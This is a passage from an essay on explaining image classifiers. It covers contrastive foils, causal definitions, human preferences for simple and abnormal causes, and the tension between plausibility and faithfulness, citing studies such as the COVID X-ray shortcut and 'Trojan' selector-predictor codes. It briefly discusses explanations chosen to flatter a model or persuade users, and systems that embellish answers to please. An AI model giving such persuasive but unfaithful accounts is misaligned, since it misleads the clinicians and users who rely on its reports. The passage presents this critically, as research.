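| Ears and muzzle | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 2.6 |
| Grey coat | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Snow | 2.6 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 6.0 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 |

A faithful answer to "Why a wolf rather than a sheep?" is "because of the ears and muzzle", while a faithful answer to "Why a wolf rather than a husky?" is "because of the snow". Without the snow, the husky score would be higher than the wolf score, 3.6 to 3.4, and the sheep score would fall to 0.3.

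A map for "wolf" alone would highlight the head and the snow about equally. Someone who wondered about a husky might reasonably conclude from the highlighted head that the classifier had detected something wolfish in the face, although the face slightly favoured "husky".

### Computing the contrast

The simplest way to compute a contrastive map is to explain the difference between two scores instead of a single score. With Grad-CAM, an analyst takes the gradient of the wolf score minus the husky score. Evidence that supports both labels equally cancels out, as shared causes do in Lipton's account. With RISE, the analyst weights each random mask by the wolf probability minus the husky probability. Showing the two ordinary maps side by side is not enough, because the user still has to find the difference, which is Miller's criticism of such explanations.

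An ordinary RISE map has an implicit foil. A classifier's probabilities add up to 1, so the probability of "wolf" falls whenever the combined probability of the other labels rises. The map is therefore an answer to "why a wolf rather than anything else on the list?" Lipton thinks such general contrasts are often too vague to answer well, because a thing can fail to happen in so many ways.

His own condition also works less smoothly for a classifier labelling a single photograph. It works best when there are two actual cases to compare, such as two patients of whom only one fell ill. The photograph provides only one case, as does a thermometer whose mercury rises rather than falls.

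Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, dealt with this by supplying a second case: a photograph that the network assigns to the foil. For the wolf, the procedure would be:

1. Run the wolf photograph and a husky photograph through the first part of the network, which turns each into a grid of features.
2. Try replacing each cell of the wolf's grid with each cell of the husky's, and keep the replacement that raises the husky probability most.
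3. Repeat until the network's output changes to "husky".
4. Highlight the exchanged regions in both photographs.

The resulting explanation is "if this region had looked like that one, the label would have been husky". It has some claim to faithfulness because making the swap changed the model's output. But a grid that combines parts of two animals may not correspond to any possible photograph, a weakness shared by deletion tests. The explanation also depends on which husky picture the analyst chooses, since the search can only swap in what that picture contains.

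Later methods use an image generator to redraw the photograph until the label changes. The new picture looks more natural, but the generator may alter the coat, the eyes and the background together, and the viewer can't tell which change was necessary. One remedy is to let the user restrict the edit. *Exploring Effectiveness of Explanations for Appropriate Trust* (Verhagen, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2022) points to work in which users specify the regions the explanation should cover. A user could then ask what would have to change in the background alone for the label to change.

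Lipton remarks that the ideal comparison would be between a case and the same case in a world where the effect did not occur. Nobody can observe that for a patient, but a researcher with a classifier can come close by changing one thing in the picture and running the same network again. In this respect, contrastive questions are easier to answer about machines than about most of the events philosophers had in mind.

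### What doctors ask for

If a good explanation depends on the question, people with different jobs should want different explanations. *CheXplain* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 38 radiologists and 39 referring physicians, the doctors who send patients for scans and receive the reports. The radiologists described how they explain their findings. The referring physicians described the explanations they get from radiologists and those they would expect from a hypothetical AI that read chest X-rays.

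Almost all the referring physicians (38 of 39) said they would be likely to trust a human radiologist, but only about a third expressed trust in the AI. The physicians were more likely to want an explanation from the AI when they thought it was wrong and they were right, or when they weren't sure who was right. This fits the pragmatic account well, since the physician's own diagnosis is the foil. The radiologists, in turn, wanted referring physicians to ask a focused question so that they could give a more specific answer.

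Xie and colleagues also found that referring physicians often wanted justification, meaning information from outside the image that supports the result. They recommend more explanation for people who analyse medical data, such as radiologists, and more justification for those who use the analysis. The recommendation for analysts has less evidence behind it, because the radiologists answered as people who give explanations, not as users of AI.

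The second half creates a problem for faithfulness. The AI's only input is a single chest X-ray, so a patient's fever or medical history can't be part of why it made the diagnosis, even though they may be excellent reasons to believe it. Miller makes the same distinction, saying that a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how anyone reached it. Software can offer both a justification and an account of how the AI reached its diagnosis without deceiving anyone if it labels them separately.

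The researchers then built a prototype and tried it with six medical professionals, who afterwards gave more detailed and accurate explanations of the AI. The diagnoses it displayed were real model outputs, but the rest of the explanatory material came from clinical reports or from a radiologist who worked with the team. The prototype is therefore evidence about what doctors find helpful, but it didn't test whether a model could generate truthful explanations of this kind.

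Eye movements also vary with the task. *Extracting, predicting, and explaining human visual reasoning*, a University of Missouri dissertation, divides eye-tracking records into short, meaningful sequences and identifies patterns that distinguish tasks and levels of expertise. This is only indirect support, because people who look at a picture differently don't necessarily want different explanations of it. The dissertation also proposes a vision model that uses information about the task to weight each part of the image. In such a model, a map that changes with the task may reflect a change in what the model used, not just in the presentation.

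### Flattering foils

Someone who asks what started a fire doesn't want to hear about oxygen, so leaving out causes is usually legitimate. But it can also be a way to hide causes that matter. A company selling the wolf classifier could demonstrate it with the question "why a wolf rather than a sheep?" Every map would faithfully highlight the ears and muzzle, and customers would not learn that the classifier also relies on snow.

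In his survey, Miller notes that an explainer may want to win trust while the listener wants to understand. He suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation could sometimes be better if the goal is to get people to act in a positive way. Giving such an explanation would break Grice's rule against saying what one believes to be false or lacks evidence for. The pragmatic account is compatible with faithfulness only if every answer must be true, and an explainer who wants to persuade has a motive to drop that requirement.

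Defenders of selection can reply that an incomplete explanation can still be tested. If the ears and muzzle favoured "wolf" over "sheep", removing that evidence should shrink the gap between those scores, and in the invented example the gap shrinks from 3.3 to 0.7. The claim that they favoured "wolf" over "husky" fails the same test, because that gap grows from 2.1 to 2.4.

This check catches false answers, but not a foil that makes the model look better than it is. To catch that, users need to be able to choose the foil, or at least see the contrast with the runner-up label. Here the runner-up is "husky", and asking about it shows that the model relied on the snow. The runner-up won't always reveal a shortcut, because two labels can share one, as "wolf" and "sheep" do.

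Incomplete explanations can cause problems even when nobody is hiding anything. Miller describes an experiment by Kulesza and colleagues with a program that recommended songs. Participants least liked the explanations that were accurate but incomplete, and these led to more requests for clarification. Explanations that were complete but partly inaccurate helped participants understand the program better, although they reduced trust. Song recommendations differ greatly from medical images, but the requests for clarification suggest that a short answer works better when the person can ask another question.

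## The case for naming causes

People who ask why something happened usually want to know what caused it. The causal account therefore holds that a good explanation names the causes of the outcome. This standard can differ from faithfulness, although the two sound the same. People prefer some causes to others for reasons that have nothing to do with the model, and the causes they have in mind may not be in the model at all.

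### Causes as things that make a difference

In an influential interventionist account from 2003, the philosopher James Woodward defined X as a cause of Y if some intervention on X would change Y, provided the intervention does not affect Y by any other route. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring rain, so the barometer is not a cause of the storm.

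The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses the charge that defining causes through interventions is circular, because an intervention is itself a way of causing something. The charge matters less for a classifier, since anyone who can run it can carry out the interventions and see what happens. In the invented X-ray example, blanking the metal marker sharply lowered the pneumonia probability, so the marker was a cause of the output.

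Deletion tests are also hard to interpret under Woodward's condition about other routes, because blanking out the marker leaves a hole that may itself affect the output. Swapping the marker for another that a hospital might really use would be a cleaner intervention.

### Causes in the world and causes in the model

"Why pneumonia?" can mean "Why does the image show pneumonia?" or "Why did the model output 'pneumonia'?" The answer to the first question is that an infection filled part of the lung with fluid, which absorbs more X-rays than air does, and this made the pixels there white. The answer to the second is about which pixels affected the model's score and so caused the label. A doctor may expect the first answer, but faithfulness concerns only the second.

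The two answers can have nothing in common. Oh and Jin (2026) discuss a real version of the metal marker in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues published a study of networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps highlighted the lungs, but also the markers that show left and right, the edges of the image and the outline of the heart. Swapping the markers between positive and negative images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images came from different sources, so differences between the sources predicted the label. On images from new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

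The maps correctly showed what the model relied on. But they highlighted a marker in the same way as a cloudy lung, and only someone who knew about X-rays could tell which was a sign of disease.

### When no single change makes a difference

Some outputs have several causes, and changing one at a time can fail to reveal any of them. Suppose a classifier outputs "bus" if the vehicle's body is yellow, or if the picture contains both wheels and a road, and a photograph shows all three. Changing any one of them alone would leave the output as "bus".

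| Removed from the photograph | Output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Bus |
| Yellow | Bus |
| Wheels | Bus |
| Road | Bus |
| Wheels and road | Bus |
| Yellow and wheels | Not a bus |
| Yellow and road | Not a bus |
| All three | Not a bus |

Removing any one feature leaves the output unchanged, yet something must have produced it. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a definition of "actual cause" for such cases. Roughly, a feature that was present is an actual cause if removing it would change the output under some other setting of the remaining features. Further conditions rule out cases where those other changes alone would alter the output. Yellow is an actual cause because removing it would change the output if the wheels were missing. Wheels and road are also actual causes, because removing either would change the output if the body were not yellow. Halpern later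 revised the definition so that the remaining features keep their actual values and a cause can consist of several features. Under the revised definition, the causes are yellow and wheels together, and yellow and road together.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for such combinations among a model's concepts. They define two kinds of set:

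- A minimal sufficient set preserves the output when every other concept is gone, and stops doing so if it loses any member. For the bus, these sets are {yellow} and {wheels, road}.
- A minimal flipping set changes the output when its members are gone and everything else stays, and no smaller part of it does the same. For the bus, these sets are {yellow, wheels} and {yellow, road}.

Every flipping set must share a member with every sufficient set, because otherwise a sufficient set would remain intact and the prediction would still be "bus". One of the paper's search algorithms uses this relationship to derive each kind of set from the other.

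All four sets are accurate, but they contain different information. The sufficient sets show what was enough to produce the output, and the flipping sets show what would have to change to alter it. Someone who wants a short answer will probably choose just one set.

### The preference for abnormal causes

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) described a machine that short-circuits only if a black wire and a red wire touch the battery at the same time. The black wire is supposed to touch the battery, but the red wire is not. One day both wires touch it, and the machine short-circuits. People were more willing to call the red wire the cause than the black wire, although the machine would not have short-circuited if either wire had stayed off the battery.

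Icard and Knobe (2016), in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity*, suggest that this happens because people judge causes by imagining alternatives, and normal alternatives come to mind more often. It is easy to imagine the red wire staying where it belongs. With Kominsky, they turned the idea into a measure in *Normality and actual causal strength* (2017). It can be written as:

strength = (1 − p) × N + p × S

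Here p is how normal the candidate cause is, from 0 to 1. N is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without it, and 0 otherwise. S is the chance that the outcome would happen with the cause present and the other factors varying as they normally do. Giving a permitted contact a normality of 0.9 and a forbidden one 0.1, the wires score as follows:

| | Red wire | Black wire |
|---|---|---|
| Both contacts permitted | 0.91 | 0.91 |
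| Red contact forbidden | 0.99 | 0.19 |

The red wire becomes slightly more of a cause, an effect called abnormal inflation. The black wire becomes much less of one, although nothing about it has changed. This is called causal supersession. The formula also implies greater inflation when the other cause is abnormal too. *Inflated inflation and superseded supersession* confirmed this prediction in a study of 1,008 people.

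If either cause is enough by itself, the preference reverses. Suppose two people walk into a room and either could have set off the motion detector. N is then 0 and S is 1, so the strength is p, and the person who was not supposed to be there should seem less of a cause. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe called this abnormal deflation and found it in two studies.

People may leave a feature out of an explanation because it seems normal, even if the model used it. Suppose a classifier outputs "deer" only when it detects both antlers and trees. People expect trees around a deer, so they may mention only the antlers. They would then be surprised when the classifier failed on a deer on a beach. Shortcuts are especially easy to omit, because a cue becomes a shortcut by regularly accompanying the label. Radiologists see markers on X-rays all the time, so a marker is unlikely to strike them as a cause.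 But once someone knows that a classifier depends on the marker, that dependence is itself abnormal and worth mentioning.

People can also draw inferences from which cause an explanation names. According to *Learning from explanations*, people told that a fire occurred because of a lit match can infer how normal it is for a match to be lit, if they know how the causes combine. If software correctly cites trees as the reason for "deer", a user might similarly but wrongly infer that trees are unusual in the classifier's deer pictures.

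### The preference for simple causes

*Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (Lombrozo, 2007) reports four experiments testing whether people prefer explanations with fewer causes. Participants read about an alien with two symptoms. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases each caused one of them. When participants had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. That choice may be sensible, since having one disease is usually more likely than having two.

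The second experiment told 144 students how many aliens had each disease. In the most extreme condition, the single disease affected 50 of 750 aliens and the other two affected 610 and 620. If the diseases were independent, having both common ones was about ten times as likely as having the rare one, but 39% of students still chose the rare one. Across conditions, participants chose as if they had started by believing the single-cause explanation was about four times as likely as the two-cause explanation.

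Choosing the simple explanation also seemed to distort what people remembered. In the third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of healthy and sick aliens instead of totals. When the single-disease explanation was half as likely as the alternative, students who chose it estimated that 19% of the population had that disease, while those who chose two diseases estimated 8%. The true figure was about 7%. The gap was similar when the odds were ten to one, but there it could have been due to chance.

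When the fourth experiment stated how many aliens had each pair of diseases, 17% of participants chose the single disease, compared with 61% at the same odds in the second experiment. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one had a smaller effect, if any, and 46% still chose the single disease. So people can accept a more complex explanation when the evidence for it is explicit. An analyst can often supply such evidence for a classifier by removing combinations of features and reporting the results.

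People prefer explanations with fewer causes partly because they ignore absent causes. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo consider three independent causes, each present 80% of the time. The explanation "A, but neither B nor C" has a probability of 3.2%, while "B and C, but not A" has a probability of 12.8%. Someone who ignores the absences compares 80% for A with 64% for B and C, and picks the first explanation even though it is less likely. In three studies with 982 people, participants tended to ignore absences even when the explanations stated them. This tendency could be a problem for explanations of image models, whose outputs may depend on what a picture lacks.

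A network also may not share people's preference for simplicity. Piasini, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Occam's razor guides human decision-making*, found that people kept preferring simpler explanations of uncertain data even when this hurt their performance, while certain artificial neural networks did not. This is a reason not to assume that the simplest account of a network's output is the true one.

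### Which cause of "bus" would a person offer?

A preference for simplicity favours "because it is yellow", which is also sufficient by itself. But this preference may be weaker here than among the aliens. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* compared several causal structures in a study of 544 adults. The preference for one cause was strongest when there were two independent effects to explain. It was only modest when the choice was between one cause and two that jointly produced a single effect, which is the structure in the bus example.

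Some evidence goes against naming a single cause. *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations* found that people preferred citing several jointly sufficient factors to citing the one factor that differed between two cases. That would count against answering "because of the wheels", since wheels need a road, but not against answering "yellow".

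Normality makes the answer depend on who is asking, even when the classifier's rule stays the same. Suppose wheels and road each have a normality of 0.9. For someone who rarely sees yellow buses, yellow might have a normality of 0.2. The formula then gives yellow a strength of 0.20 and wheels 0.83, so this person should cite the wheels or the road. For someone used to yellow school buses, yellow might also have a normality of 0.9. The strengths are then almost equal, at 0.90 for yellow and 0.89 for wheels, and simplicity could favour yellow.

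The most likely answer is therefore "yellow", at least from people who are used to yellow buses. This answer is true but invites a false prediction. Someone who hears only "because it is yellow" will probably expect painting the bus white to change the output, and it wouldn't. Someone who hears "because it has wheels and is on a road" will make the same mistake about removing the road. The flipping sets would correct both predictions, but people may not think to ask for them.

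### Minimal sets in real classifiers

For a toy rule, software could simply print the rule. Canizales and colleagues looked for the minimal sets in networks whose rule nobody can write down. Their method has four steps:

1. Run captions that mention a concept, such as "harbour", through the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. The average result is a direction that stands for the concept.
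2. Learn a linear map between the classifier's internal representation of images and CLIP's, so that the direction has a meaning for the classifier.
3. Erase chosen concepts from the representation of an image, for example by removing the part that points in their directions.
4. Map the result back, run the last stage of the classifier, and check whether the label has changed.

With 300 concepts there are 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations, too many to test. The researchers therefore assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the output away from the original label, and they support this assumption with experiments. If it holds, they need only one run to check whether a candidate set is sufficient. The bus rule satisfies the assumption, but a rule in which some concept counts against the label might not.

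The tests covered CLIP and two older classifiers, ResNet18 and VGG19, using pictures of animals and objects and satellite images. They produced more minimal sets than anyone could read. With one combination of search and erasure methods, photographs that ResNet18 correctly labelled "car" had an average of 548 sufficient sets and 1,602 flipping sets each. Any causal explanation of such a network therefore has to be selective.

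Selection may leave out less than these numbers suggest. For each of the four behaviours in the main results, such as VGG19 mistaking lakes for pasture, at least one erasure method found five or fewer sets that together applied to every image. Sets of one or two concepts also applied to more images than larger sets did, which favours short explanations. But a set that applies to every picture of a car is not a complete account of any of them. The same picture may contain other sufficient sets, just as wheels and a road are present alongside yellow.

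To see whether the explanations were plausible, the researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, label each concept as relevant or irrelevant. The explanations tended to be plausible, but a substantial share mixed relevant and irrelevant concepts. One common explanation for CLIP's label "ship" combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". Another, for satellite pictures of crops, was the single word "fairy".

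CLIP probably does not detect fairies in farmland. The intervention shows that something in the representation affects the output, but the name for it depends on the captions and, for the other classifiers, on the linear map, so an explanation can identify a real cause and still misname it. Canizales and colleagues acknowledge this problem for VGG19, whose explanations were the least plausible, and suggest that the cause may be poor maps rather than the classifier's own logic.

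Some of the sets also include concepts that the representation points away from. One flipping set for a ship contained "bay" as present and "countryside" as absent. If people tend to ignore absences, they may think this explanation is only about bays.

The paper also shows how easily the two meanings of "cause" are confused. It describes water in pictures of ships as correlated with the label but not causal. This is true of the world, since water does not make something a ship. But if erasing the water changes the model's output, the water is a cause in the model, and a faithful explanation has to include it.

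### Causal relevance in vision-language models

A vision-language model can write out causes in ordinary sentences. *Diagnosing Causal Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Structured Relevance Graphs* (Pratama, Han and Ding, 2026) introduces ViLCaR, a benchmark that tests whether models name the right causes. Its roughly 12,500 examples come mainly from existing collections of questions about images. Each example has a graph of the objects, attributes, relations and background assumptions that support the correct answer. For "Have these people just married?", the graph includes a wedding dress, a suit and a decorated cake, along with the assumption that such a cake indicates a wedding.

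A vision-language model drafted the graphs, and other vision models removed items they could not find in the picture. A language model then removed whatever it did not need to reach the answer. Fifteen people checked a sample of 30 graphs and disagreed with less than 15% on each criterion.

The benchmark scores a model on whether it mentions the relevant factors, whether its reasoning connects them to the answer, and whether the answer is right. Pratama and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, in three ways.

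| | Question only | With worked examples | With causal graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant factors | 0.458 | 0.455 | 0.488 |
| Reasoning | 0.652 | 0.654 | 0.690 |
| Correct answers | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.768 |

Ordinary examples made almost no difference. Graphs in the prompt improved the stated reasons a little but barely changed accuracy. Pratama and colleagues conclude that the model lacks structural guidance more than it lacks the ability to reason. That conclusion is tentative at best, because it rests on one model and gains of three or four points.

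They also argue that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts. That may well be true, but the scores can't show it. The benchmark compares the model's written reasons with a graph of good reasons, and never changes the picture to test what the answer depends on. A model could name the dress and the cake because they are the usual signs of a wedding, while its answer depended on something else. In the terms used here, the benchmark measures plausibility. Even as an account of the world, its graphs describe evidence more than causes, since a cake is a sign of a wedding but doesn't cause one.

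Interventions on the written steps themselves would be needed to connect the stated causes to the answer.

### Similar performance, different causes

Suppose one classifier outputs "bus" for anything yellow, and another does so for anything with wheels on a road. Both will output "bus" for any photograph of a yellow bus in traffic, but accurate explanations of the two outputs would name different causes, and neither would explain why a person calls the object a bus.

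Something similar may happen with real networks. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) trained models to predict how authentic people find AI-generated images. They used 1,367 images with ratings from 25 people, and attached a small trainable component to each of six existing networks. The best two models' predictions correlated with the ratings at 0.62 and 0.63, compared with an estimated maximum of 0.82 given how much the raters disagreed.

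The researchers then retrained each model ten times and compared the Grad-CAM maps. Maps from the same architecture were similar, with average correlations from 0.78 to 0.99, but agreement between architectures was generally weak. When the researchers masked patches of the image and recorded how the prediction changed, the resulting maps had almost no correlation between architectures on average, except for two closely related networks, VGG16 and VGG19, at 0.35.

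The agreement within an architecture is less impressive than it looks, because the large pretrained part of each network never changed. The disagreement between architectures comes partly from the method. Masking gives detailed, unsmoothed maps, which are less likely to match than blurry ones, and the researchers compared only one trained version of each architecture. But at least some of the models did use different information. The two VGG networks predicted authenticity by tracking image quality, which was closely related to authenticity in the ratings. Once the researchers controlled for quality, those networks' predictions had almost no relation to authenticity.

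One model's heat map can't be relied on to show why an image looks fake to a person, even if the model predicts people's opinions well. Averaging the predictions of 60 trained models raised the correlation to 0.73. The researchers could also produce masking maps for the combined predictor, but those maps describe the predictor and still need to be compared with evidence about people.

### What a perfect explanation would leave out

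Oh and Jin argue that better models and better explanation methods cannot by themselves close the gap between causes in the model and causes in the world. Reliability tests compare a model's predictions with real outcomes, while faithfulness tests compare an explanation with the model. Neither kind of test examines how the disease or other phenomenon works.

The argument uses three cases. The COVID-19 networks are the easiest, because tests at new hospitals exposed the shortcut. In the second case, the shortcut holds everywhere. Suppose healthy and sick patients always lie differently on the X-ray table. A model that detects posture and a model that detects disease would then make identical predictions on every available image, so more testing of the same kind could not distinguish them. An image of a sick patient lying like a healthy one would distinguish the models, but someone has to create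 that case deliberately or know where to look for it.

In the third case, the model is right about every possible input and uses no shortcut. It could still reach its answers by a process unlike the one in nature, since different mechanisms can produce the same results. A faithful explanation would then describe the model's process, and a scientist who read it as a description of the natural process would be wrong.

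One reply is to build known causes into the model, so that its structure has to match the world's. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a model could describe the world. But the explanation would only repeat causal knowledge that the modeller had supplied.

The argument is philosophical and does not estimate how often the features a model uses differ from the causes of the phenomenon. Even if it is right, faithful explanations can still suggest hypotheses for scientists to test by other means. The argument is against inferring that a feature produces a phenomenon from the fact that a model used it. A doctor deciding whether to trust a diagnosis of pneumonia doesn't need that inference. If the model depends on posture, she needs an explanation that shows this, even if it teaches her little about pneumonia.

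## Whether explanations should aim to match what people expect

People seem to want explanations that proceed step by step, answer their question and name causes, but that doesn't mean designers should try to satisfy them. Some researchers think plausibility is the wrong goal. Others give priority to people who have to act on a model's output. A third view is that an explanation should be faithful and also mean what its reader takes it to mean.

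### The case against plausibility as a goal

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, argue that plausibility serves the explainer more than the person who asked. People explain things to teach, to check someone's understanding, to assign blame or to persuade. Someone who asks why an AI system made a decision wants to understand the decision, and gains nothing from being persuaded that it was right. When the output is wrong, a convincing explanation turns an innocent mistake into something closer to a lie. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore treat the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue. They would let users judge whether a model's steps were sensible once they understand them.

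In *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023) make a similar argument about evaluating explainable AI (XAI). They cite a review by Nauta and colleagues, in which 68 of 181 papers that quantitatively tested a new explanation method used plausibility, more than used any other criterion. Jin and colleagues compare an explanation method to a telescope, which should show what is there. An explanation method should show the model's decision process, so a human rationale is the wrong standard for judging it.

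Choosing the explanation method whose maps best match radiologists' outlines does not improve the classifier, but it makes the maps more convincing, probably including those for wrong answers. Jin and colleagues call a plausible explanation of a wrong answer a misleading explanation. They tested 16 methods on classifiers that graded brain tumours and found that methods with more plausible maps also tended to produce more misleading explanations. This is partly true by definition, since an explanation has to be plausible to count as misleading. But it does suggest that the more plausible methods made explanations more convincing for wrong answers as well as correct ones.

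They also prove that if an explanation's plausibility is unrelated to whether the AI is right, it can't help a person and an AI together outperform the better of the two alone. In an invented example, a doctor is right 80% of the time and an AI 85%, and the doctor either accepts the AI's answer or uses her own. If she accepts 90% of its answers whether or not they are right, the team's accuracy is 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.80, or 84.5%. This is a weighted average of the two accuracies, so it can't exceed the higher one. If plausible explanations instead mostly accompany right answers, she might accept 95% of the AI's right answers and only 40% of its wrong ones. The team's accuracy would then rise to about 91%, assuming the two make mistakes independently.

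Jin and colleagues therefore accept plausibility as a means to an end. An implausible map can be a useful warning if such maps tend to accompany errors. With existing methods, this link is weak at best. In Jin and colleagues' earlier work on brain tumours, the correlation between a map's plausibility and the quality of the model's decision was about 0.3 to 0.4.

Evidence that plausible maps lead doctors to agree with an AI comes from a study of 35 neurosurgeons, who each graded tumours in 25 scans with an AI's help. They rated how closely each map matched their own judgement, from 0 to 10. The average rating was 6.45 when their final decision agreed with the AI and 3.82 when it did not. The maps may have persuaded them, but doctors who already agreed with the AI may also have rated its maps more generously.

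Other researchers defend plausibility as a goal. Dembinsky and colleagues list it as a desirable quality because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) goes further, arguing that an explanation must be plausible to be intelligible, and intelligible to be useful.

Jin and colleagues give a counterexample to that stronger claim. A classifier that distinguishes bees from flies labels a picture "bee", and its explanation highlights a flower and describes the flower's features in words. The description helps the reader understand what the classifier did, but it doesn't make the flower a more plausible reason to call the insect a bee.

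### The case for putting usefulness first

Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, focus on people who have to act on an AI system's recommendation. In their example, the system recommends a change in medication and displays a score for each factor, such as +0.12 for age and −0.08 for blood pressure. These scores are meant to answer "How did the algorithm decide?", but a clinician wants to know "Why does this make sense?" To answer the clinician's question, the researchers propose "Explanatory AI", which uses generative models that can draw on medical knowledge and hold a conversation. They intend it to complement existing explanation methods.

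Their user evidence comes from interviews with six nursing staff in German home care, whom they also observed at work. The staff preferred concrete examples to theory and wanted explanations tied to the patient or task. One record describes a wish for systems that "talk like a human being, not like a manual". When busy, they wanted only the main point, and they often read just the first sentence of a long text. None said they wanted to understand how the algorithm worked.

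This is good evidence that technical explanations didn't suit these workers, but weaker evidence of what they would want to know about a faulty model. Much of what they asked for was help with their jobs, such as phrases for documentation, translations, and videos showing how to apply a bandage. People also rarely ask about a problem they have no reason to suspect. A nurse might care a great deal that a recommendation depended on a metal marker, even if she had never asked how the system worked. Meske and colleagues designed example interfaces but did not test them on users.

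They also interviewed six AI experts, who were more worried about accuracy. One warned that a false explanation could be especially dangerous in medicine. Another said that moving away from the model's own numbers makes it harder to trace the source of information, and that "the further you go out, the higher the danger scale goes up". A third worried that a generative system would embellish its answers to please the user.

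One expert also pointed out that a generative system can add something correct that played no part in the original classification. Such additions are harder to catch than false statements because they agree with medical textbooks. Meske and colleagues respond by separating five qualities that an explanation may need. The table applies them to the invented X-ray classifier that relied on a metal marker. In this example, the patient's lung really is hazy, and the explanation is "The hazy patch in the lung suggests pneumonia."

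| Quality | What it requires | Does the explanation have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | It makes sense to the reader | Yes |
| Fidelity | It matches what the model relied on | No |
| Truthfulness | It is factually correct | Yes |
| Domain validity | It agrees with accepted medical knowledge | Yes |
| Actionability | It supports a responsible decision | Doubtful, because it hides a reason to distrust the model |

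Meske and colleagues accept "reduced completeness rather than reduced correctness". A system may leave out a secondary factor but never assert a reason that the model's decision does not support. As the stakes rise, they allow less simplification and require stricter checks. A system that can't verify an explanation should withhold it by default. Their position is much closer to Jacovi and Goldberg's than the emphasis on usefulness might suggest.

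Explanatory AI can still produce unfaithful explanations in practice. Domain experts and the organisation that deploys the system decide which factors it must always mention, and they may not think to include a metal marker. The question "Why does this make sense?" also presupposes that the output makes sense, so a system built to answer it may produce reasons to support a wrong diagnosis. And when Explanatory AI operates without a separate decision model, Meske and colleagues define fidelity as agreement with the sources it draws on. An explanation can meet that standard without describing how any classifier reached its output.

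In the opinion paper *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) are more willing to separate usefulness from faithfulness. They argue that language models' explanations of their own outputs can be highly plausible and highly actionable even when their faithfulness is questionable. That may be true when the user can check the advice independently, but it is less reassuring when the explanation is the user's main reason for trusting the output.

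The psychology of sensemaking, or how people interpret unclear situations, is relevant to both sides of this dispute. *Sensible AI* (2022) applies the work of the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who argued that people need a good story more than an accurate one. A good story is coherent, memorable and consistent with past experience. People who already have plausible explanations are not inclined to search for the accurate one among them. In the paper's example, a radiologist using a model that relies on spurious correlations may not try to interpret its saliency map accurately.

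Weick's claim is about what people do, not what they should do. It gives designers a reason to present a faithful explanation as a coherent story, since people may otherwise ignore the explanation. It also implies that a plausible but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous, because readers may stop looking for the faithful one.

### Faithful explanations that still mislead

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness, as researchers usually define it, is not enough. They studied text classifiers made of two parts. A selector highlights some of the words, and a predictor sees only those words and outputs a label. Researchers accepted the highlights as faithful because the predictor provably had no other input. Readers naturally assume that the predictor drew its conclusion from the meaning of the words, but nothing in the training guarantees this. The two parts could instead learn a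 code:

1. The selector reads a film review and decides that it is positive.
2. It highlights words near the beginning. For a negative review, it would highlight words near the end.
3. The predictor ignores what the words mean and outputs "positive" because of where they are.

Jacovi and Goldberg call this a Trojan explanation because it carries information in a way its reader would not expect. To test whether such codes were possible in practice, they gave another classifier only the pattern of highlighted and unhighlighted positions, not the words, and had it predict the original model's decision. On SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the classifier was right 59.7% of the time for one system and 62.8% for another, compared with 50% for guessing. For a third system, which trains the selector and predictor separately, it was right 52.2% of the time.

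The patterns therefore contained some information about the decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used that information. The patterns and decisions could also be linked for another reason, for instance if reviewers tend to put praise and complaints in different parts of a sentence.

These results come from text, but Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a much clearer case in images. They trained L2X, another system with a selector and a predictor, on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, and let the selector reveal only one pixel of each. The predictor was right 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, but the selector can encode the answer in its choice of which of the 784 pixels to reveal.

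The researchers then trained a separate evaluator on random selections of pixels, so that it could not learn the code. Given the pixels L2X had selected, the evaluator was right only 11.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. A map of that pixel would be faithful in the narrow sense that the predictor received no other input, but it would mislead anyone who thought the pixel's content was the evidence.

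L2X distinguished enlarged hearts from normal ones on chest X-rays with 75.0% accuracy, using a few selected patches. The evaluator's accuracy on the same patches was 54.0%. This gap is weaker evidence of a code because the evaluator had learned from images with about half the patches visible and may have performed poorly with so few.

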